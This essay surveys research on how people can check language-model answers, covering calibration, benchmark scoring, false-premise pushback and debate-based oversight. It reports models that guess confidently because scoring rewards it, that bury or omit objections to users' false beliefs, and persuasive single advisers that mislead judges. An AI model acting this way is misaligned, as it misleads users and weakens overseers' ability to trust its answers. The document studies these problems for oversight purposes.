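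Many people say they check some of a model's answers but not others. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively, and 11% never did.

The 38% is probably too high for the general public. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and showed participants an example of a false answer, which may have made them more cautious. Some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries without question. Other surveys the researchers cite found much less checking. In a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

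Some selective checkers, about a quarter of participants, described checking more when a mistake would have serious consequences, which is consistent with the comparison of costs. Others checked only when an answer looked wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. This can work in a familiar field, where a false statement will probably contradict something the reader knows. In an unfamiliar field, strange answers may be right, like the lawyer's reply about the fence, and wrong ones may seem ordinary. A non-expert who checks only odd-looking answers will miss the kind of mistake that approval training made more common in the reading experiment. Deciding by the stakes, before reading the answer, at least doesn't require her to notice that something is wrong.

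## Do models show when they are likely to be wrong?

A model could make checking much easier by warning its user which answers are likely to be wrong. The warnings would have to be accurate, and the usual measure of that is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states a confidence of 95%, 75% or 55% each time:

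| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 7 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 10 points |

This model is overconfident at every level. Its average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 points

Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful warnings. The model got 71 answers right, so if it had stated 71% confidence every time, its average gap would have been zero, but its user would not have known which answers to check. The overconfident model helps her more. If she has time to check 20 answers and picks those given 55% confidence, she will look at 11 of the 29 errors, compared with about six if she picked 20 at random.

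A second measure, the AUC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The model in the table scores about 0.73.

### GPT-4 before and after its later training

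In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU by comparing the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely before GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, but much less closely afterwards. The same training barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so it seems to have harmed the model's calibration more than its knowledge.

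*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning to predict text produces good calibration. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. In a simplified case with two possible continuations, a model that gives 80% to one that occurs 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.78. Giving it 60% would lower the penalty to 0.67, so training pushes the probability towards the true rate. Later training optimises for other goals, such as high ratings from people, and may not correct the probabilities in this way.

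A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only on text prediction to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

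Later training can also make a model more truthful. After training on human feedback, GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA, a test in which some of the wrong answers are popular sayings. The aim is to keep that benefit without losing calibration.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models go on guessing because tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% likely to be right therefore expects 0.3 points from a guess and none from admitting doubt. With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, the expected score for a guess is

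0.3 − 0.7 × k

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for the guess | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 0.07 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

The traditional correction for guessing on four-option tests, a penalty of a third, still rewards a guess that is only slightly better than blind.

Scoring that counts only correct answers can rank the less trustworthy of two models higher. Suppose both models can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 72 on average, with 28 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would average 44 and the first would still score 60.

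Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" fewer points than a fair answer containing a false statement. The paper proposes penalizing wrong answers on the main benchmarks and stating the required confidence in each question's instructions, because otherwise it is unclear how cautious a model should be. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty would be t / (1 − t), so a 90% threshold gives a penalty of nine points.

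The arithmetic is correct, but it can't show how much of models' guessing comes from benchmark scores. Developers don't simply train on those scores, and human ratings can also favour answers that sound confident.

Training experiments confirm that rewards affect guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a rule that gives a model full credit for either answering correctly or explicitly saying it is uncertain. Before training with this rule, Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer. Afterward, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of short factual answers, and 27.5% of GPQA's science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by about 18 percentage points on PopQA, to 40.2%, and by 11.5 points on GPQA, to 60.9%. It gave somewhat fewer right answers overall, but mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

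That rule alone would give full marks to a model that never answered, so the size of the reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on competition mathematics. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### What happens when errors cost points

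AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, does penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that not answering is better than answering wrongly. Their score is

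index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero, so a model that answered only when it had a better than even chance of being right could expect a score above zero. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The instructions didn't state the size of the penalty for wrong answers, so some models may have answered at too low a level of confidence, but most models clearly answered too many questions for a test that scored refusals higher than wrong answers.

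Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table combines the first results with The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and later figures from Artificial Analysis. Subtracting the index from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. Most figures in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

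| Model | Right | Index | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | −10 | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 13 | 40% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

Excluding partly correct answers, about 74% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were right, compared with 54% of Claude 4.1 Opus's. But when Fable couldn't give the right answer, it was more likely than Opus to give a wrong one instead of declining. Most of the improvement between the two models therefore comes from greater factual knowledge, and the fact that a model answered is still a poor sign that the answer is right.

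GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44. At least three results from other models or settings matched or exceeded its accuracy, and the lowest of these was 65%, so Astra answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly. It seems to have scored well partly by making fewer errors. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but scored 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

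A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could achieve it by declining almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. The index avoids this problem by rewarding right answers, but its one-point penalty for wrong answers may be too small for some uses. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, Claude Fable 5.1's answers would score 67 − 9 × 24 = −149 per 100 questions. Its score would be higher if it could adjust to the greater harm by declining more often.

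These results come from deliberately hard questions, so they overstate how often models would be wrong on everyday ones. The two Claude models named Fable ran with a fallback model, which may have supplied some of their answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes results for version 1.1 of the test, which may not be comparable with these.

### What readers believe the model knows

A model's internal probabilities contain finer information than a refusal does about whether it is likely to be wrong, but chatbot users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with people's confidence in the models' answers. They used answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to MMLU questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. People read each answer with the model's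 explanation and estimated the chance that it was right.

The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The experiment did not reliably detect any advantage for readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject. On the MMLU questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

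Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of questions from different levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers used to better answers would overestimate the chance that each answer was right. This affects the AUC less, because a reader who overestimates every answer can still rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

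Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were most confident with the long explanations and least confident with the bare statements, but their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, with no sign of a real difference.

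Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and AUC both improved, but the accuracy of their own final answers did not. On the multiple-choice questions, readers usually agreed with the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A good warning can help non-experts recognize when to look for help, but they still need another source for the right answer.

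### Asking a model how sure it is

Users can ask a model for a confidence figure even when its internal probabilities are hidden. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested such figures from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in September 2026. Each model gave a short answer and its confidence together. The average calibration gap was 2.9 points for DeepSeek Flash and 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 5, and the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.94 respectively.

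Those are very good results, but DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so a few different answers could change them considerably. The researchers also rechecked every answer that the scoring software marked wrong, but apparently not those it marked right. Any wrong answers it marked right would make the models look better than they were. The recheck was still worthwhile, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. It raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.

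A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about them again in equivalent words, the stated probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. Asking in a separate message can also make the stated confidence too low. When DeepSeek Flash was asked this way whether its answers were true, its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right.

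Repeating the original question was a worse guide to errors than asking for a figure. The researchers generated three more answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the first. The number that agreed had an AUC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, so getting the same answer four times is only partial evidence that it is right.

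Confidence differed less between true and false claims in longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and could not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Five false claims are too few for a precise estimate, but a user would have little reason to doubt a claim given 83% confidence.

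### When the question itself contains a mistake

All these tests measure how confident a model is in its answer. But someone in an unfamiliar field can also start from a false belief, and then a good answer to her question may do harm. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that the law gives her three months to challenge an eviction notice, and asks for help planning those months. The model could produce a sensible plan and be rightly confident in each step, yet she would miss the real deadline. She wouldn't ask whether three months was correct, because she doesn't doubt it.

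*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond to this kind of mistake. The researchers turned wrong answers from a translated version of MMLU into statements, such as "sunspots increase every hundred years." In some prompts, they asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to it, or a professor asked for academic papers. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models, and the prompts were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

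Most models challenged the false statements less often when users asked for resources than when they asked whether the statement was true. When asked for resources, the models expressed some disagreement only 65.3% of the time. They also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. A model may therefore be able to identify a false belief but not mention it, and a user who trusts her source may get less warning than one who already has doubts.

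Even when models objected, the objection was easy to miss. Replies to these requests averaged about 47 lines, with disagreement in only two or three of those lines. Across all the models, 29.4% of the replies mixed disagreement with praise or agreement, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These mixed replies typically agreed first and objected later.

The researchers then had 300 people rate statements before and after reading the models' replies. Among English speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably lowered their belief in it. Even then, just 46.7% of the final ratings described the false statement as inaccurate. When replies objected indirectly, such as by calling the statement an oversimplification, the figure was 28.7%. Results for German speakers were similar.

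Chinese speakers differed, since their beliefs were significantly corrected only by replies that began with agreement and then objected indirectly. With three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 people, so that difference could be partly chance. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining they had an exam, and real students might read more closely or check the suggested sources.

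Developers can reduce the problem by starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute". This made the models object more often, and in English some objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. But some of the added objections were to true statements, which would lead users to ignore the warnings.

### Can confidence guide checking?

A model's stated confidence can help a user decide which answers to check first. The results from Meyer and colleagues suggest that recent models give lower confidence figures to many of their wrong answers, at least on short factual questions. A low figure is therefore a good reason to check an answer further. Users have less reason to stop checking when the figure is high, because some errors come with high confidence and the figure for an answer doesn't cover a false belief in the question. Users who want to compare answers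 should also ask for the figure in the same words each time.

Good calibration in one field is poor evidence of good calibration in another. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 90 right in history and 70 in law. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because 160 of the 200 answers are right, but it is underconfident in history and overconfident in law. OpenAI's calibration test of GPT-4 could hide such differences because it combined MMLU questions in one chart.

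AA-Omniscience gives some evidence that such differences are real. In its first results, models from three different companies led the six subject areas, so Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model for the field in question. But the index combines knowledge with caution, so a different leader in law may just know more law. Meyer and colleagues also warn that calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects, and they didn't test medical or legal decisions. When a model gives 95% confidence on a housing question, the tenant can't assume a 5% risk of error unless someone has tested that model's confidence on housing law.

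## What helps a non-expert check a model's answer?

A low confidence figure gives the tenant a reason to check an answer, but she still needs a way to check it. She could question the model, read its reasoning, look up its sources or ask a second model. Judging these aids requires measuring both the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accept when using them. An aid that raises both shares equally only makes people more trusting, which does harm if the model is often wrong.

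### Questioning the model

Researchers can measure these shares only on questions with known answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, for models that are better at a task than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model without help from experts, who only mark the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, their way of using the model may also work on questions that no expert can mark. In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues used published answer keys in place of experts.

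One group answered 100 questions from MMLU. Another answered 100 questions about short stories from QuALITY, with five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words. Both groups could ask an Anthropic chatbot anything they liked.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
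| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than people or the model alone, but the results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group who didn't count as a non-expert, having scored far higher than the rest without help (84% and 89%). The model was also weak by today's standards. People may have less to add to a stronger model, as with the skin doctors who would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

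The participants' notes suggest how they caught mistakes. On MMLU, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. They also asked in a separate conversation whether each option was true or false, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and searched the story for it, which is a stronger check because the story doesn't depend on the model.

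These participants saw the right answer after each question, an advantage that a tenant usually lacks. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People discussed five questions on science, logic and probability with a chatbot that had been told which answer to argue for. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a reliable record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of noticing which chatbot was reliable. Feedback probably explains little of the success on MMLU and QuALITY, though, since accuracy there rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

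### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Each debater can gain by exposing the other's false claims, so honesty should be the better strategy as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested debate as a way to check answers with people as debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debaters could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong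 one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning an adviser.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the wrong decisions judges made after consulting a single adviser, the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. An opponent arguing for the right answer would have had a strong reason to present that evidence.

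When GPT-4 made the arguments, debate had no advantage (78% against 80%). GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was worse at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. Human judges who couldn't see the story scored 60% unaided, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

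Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using other models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. People usually consult a single model, and training on human approval can make that model more persuasive without making it right more often.

Both experiments relied on extracts that the judge knew to be genuine. Khan and colleagues accept that, without such extracts, a debater could invent a different story. Their judges lacked a text, and debate is a good way to bring out its important parts. But a tenant who could read all the housing statutes might still not know how to apply them.

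### When the judge lacks skill

Debate helps much less when the judge can see all the material but lacks the skill to use it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models weaker than the debaters as judges on tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions, with no text hidden from the judges. On these questions, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone, although they did better with debate than with a single adviser.

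That comparison with a single adviser makes debate look better than it should, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than a good model. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In the matching debates, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

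In two later studies, people judged factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people across five experiments judged claims about little-known science and technology. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after people heard the arguments.

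| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser didn't. Starting scores in the second experiment were low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain (50.6% to 58.4%) was not statistically significant.

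Rahman and colleagues' counts also imply that people ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. After three rounds with the adviser, including a chance to ask questions, people were only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a right position as a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation.

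Even after a debate, people misjudged about 30% of the COVID-19 claims and 42% of the science claims. Debaters can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### Reasons for and against

An ordinary user can get something close to a debate by asking one model to argue both for and against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared this with other explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

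Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw an argument for each answer, arguments for and against it, the full reasoning text that R1 generated before answering, or a summary of that text. The last column is the first share divided by the second, so 1 would mean that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
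|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

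Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided arguments achieved this, but their results show that the summaries also improved both shares, by smaller amounts, and that the full reasoning greatly increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. Each group also had only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a drop as large as the one from 54.2% to 46.9%.

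The effect of an explanation also depended on how well people knew the problem. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

| What people saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
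| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation. Arguments on both sides helped most when people had some idea how to solve the problem. The last column is the closest to a tenant's position. There, the full reasoning did slightly better than the two-sided arguments, but the gap is too small to mean much. Every kind of explanation in that column beat the bare answer, but none raised accuracy above 59%, and random guessing would give 50%.

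People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. Of the four kinds, they rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, 83% of the time, but people who couldn't solve the problem were least accurate with it.

Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so being suspicious helped. If people reacted the same way to a model that is right 95% of the time, 100 answers would include 5 wrong ones and 95 right ones. With arguments on both sides, people would reject about 2.7 of the wrong answers, but also about 31 of the right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The case against an answer is therefore more useful as a list of points to look up than as a reason to reject the answer outright.

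### Do sources help?

A source gives the user something to check outside the model. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of short answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. People then saw the same pair with added information. Depending on the question, this was a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on whether the answer had left out part of the topic.

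People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the added information and 165 of 300 with it. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 cases. The links caused 27 of these switches, the lists 23 and the notes 19.

This is a large effect, but the test made the sources unusually easy to use. All the added information was true, and when the worse answer had no sources, a message said so, so people needed only to notice it. A real model may cite a source that doesn't support its claim, and the experiment didn't test whether people would open the source and find out. Also, only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

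Some comments suggest that the mere presence of a source can be persuasive. One participant wrote that the quoted sources "look authoritative". The skin doctors in the earlier experiment also saw sources with the model's answers, but when the model was wrong, their final answers were also wrong about two-thirds of the time.

A non-expert can often read the cited passage and tell whether it says what the model claims. She also has to check whether the source settles her case. A housing statute may contain the exact words the model quotes, while an exception in another statute decides the matter.

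### Asking again, or asking another model

A second model can help by criticizing the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and abstract puzzles, with weaker models as judges. In three of five pairings, adding a critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rate of rejecting right ones. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer exchange between the models.

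In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections instead of just summarising them. This rule is tentative because it rests on five pairings. It points to a difficulty for the tenant, who can ask a very good critic but may not be able to test its claims about housing law.

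A non-expert might instead ask two models the same question and see whether they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each model answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 question. If they share most of their errors, both might be wrong on 8.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
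|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| They disagree | 18 | 4 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 81/82 ≈ 99% | 88/96 ≈ 92% |

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, agreement between them raises the chance that the answer is right to 99%. If they share most of their errors, agreement raises that chance only to 92%. Disagreement is a strong warning in both cases, because each model is then right only half the time. But when the models share most of their errors, they disagree on only two of every ten questions the first model gets wrong. Models trained on much the same web text can easily learn the same mistakes.

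Agreement among people who use the same chatbot can be misleading. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of the four people who had used the same chatbot by multiplying their stated probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Part of the gap comes from individual overconfidence. The rest probably comes from shared errors, since all four relied on the same model and lacked the same knowledge.

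Carro and colleagues found that groups of three to seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than single judges, whether they voted or discussed the question. In groups of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Groups of different models did the opposite, which is a reason to choose a second model from a different developer. Human judges gained much more from a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

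Putting the same question to one model several times is an even weaker check, because every answer comes from the same training. Repetition can catch mistakes the model makes only sometimes, but not those it makes every time, such as four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors in the trivia test. If the tenant's question contains a false belief about her deadline, the repeated question will contain it too.

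### Working through a legal question

The homeowner with the metal fence is a useful case because a lawyer also answered him. GPT-4o had advised him to comply with the council's refusal, but the lawyer thought a fence within the height limit needed no permission unless the house had special protection.

The homeowner can start by measuring the fence and reading the council's letter for its reasons and any deadline. If he left these facts out of his question, the model had to answer without them.

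He can then open the sections of law that the model cited and check that they exist, are still in force and match the answer's description of them. This would expose an invented citation, but it might not reveal the problem here, because the answer could cite only genuine sections and still leave out the rule about height. Similarly, when the judges who questioned a single adviser went wrong, it was most often because they never saw the key evidence.

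Asking for the other side is more likely to reveal the omission. He can start a new conversation, describe the fence without mentioning the first answer, and ask for the strongest cases for and against needing permission. A competent case for the fence would mention the height rule. He shouldn't accept the rule just because the argument sounds good, but he can now look it up in the government's planning guidance. He can also ask the council whether his house is listed or in a protected area.

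He may now have good reason to doubt the first answer, but he still can't safely rely on the second. He doesn't know whether the height rule covers his fence, whether some other restriction applies to his house, or what the council's refusal means if he never needed permission. He needs a planning lawyer to answer those questions. A mistake could be expensive, since he might take down a lawful fence or face enforcement action over an unlawful one. His own checks are still worth making, because he can now ask the lawyer whether the height rule covers his fence, which is a much narrower question than whether he has to obey the council.
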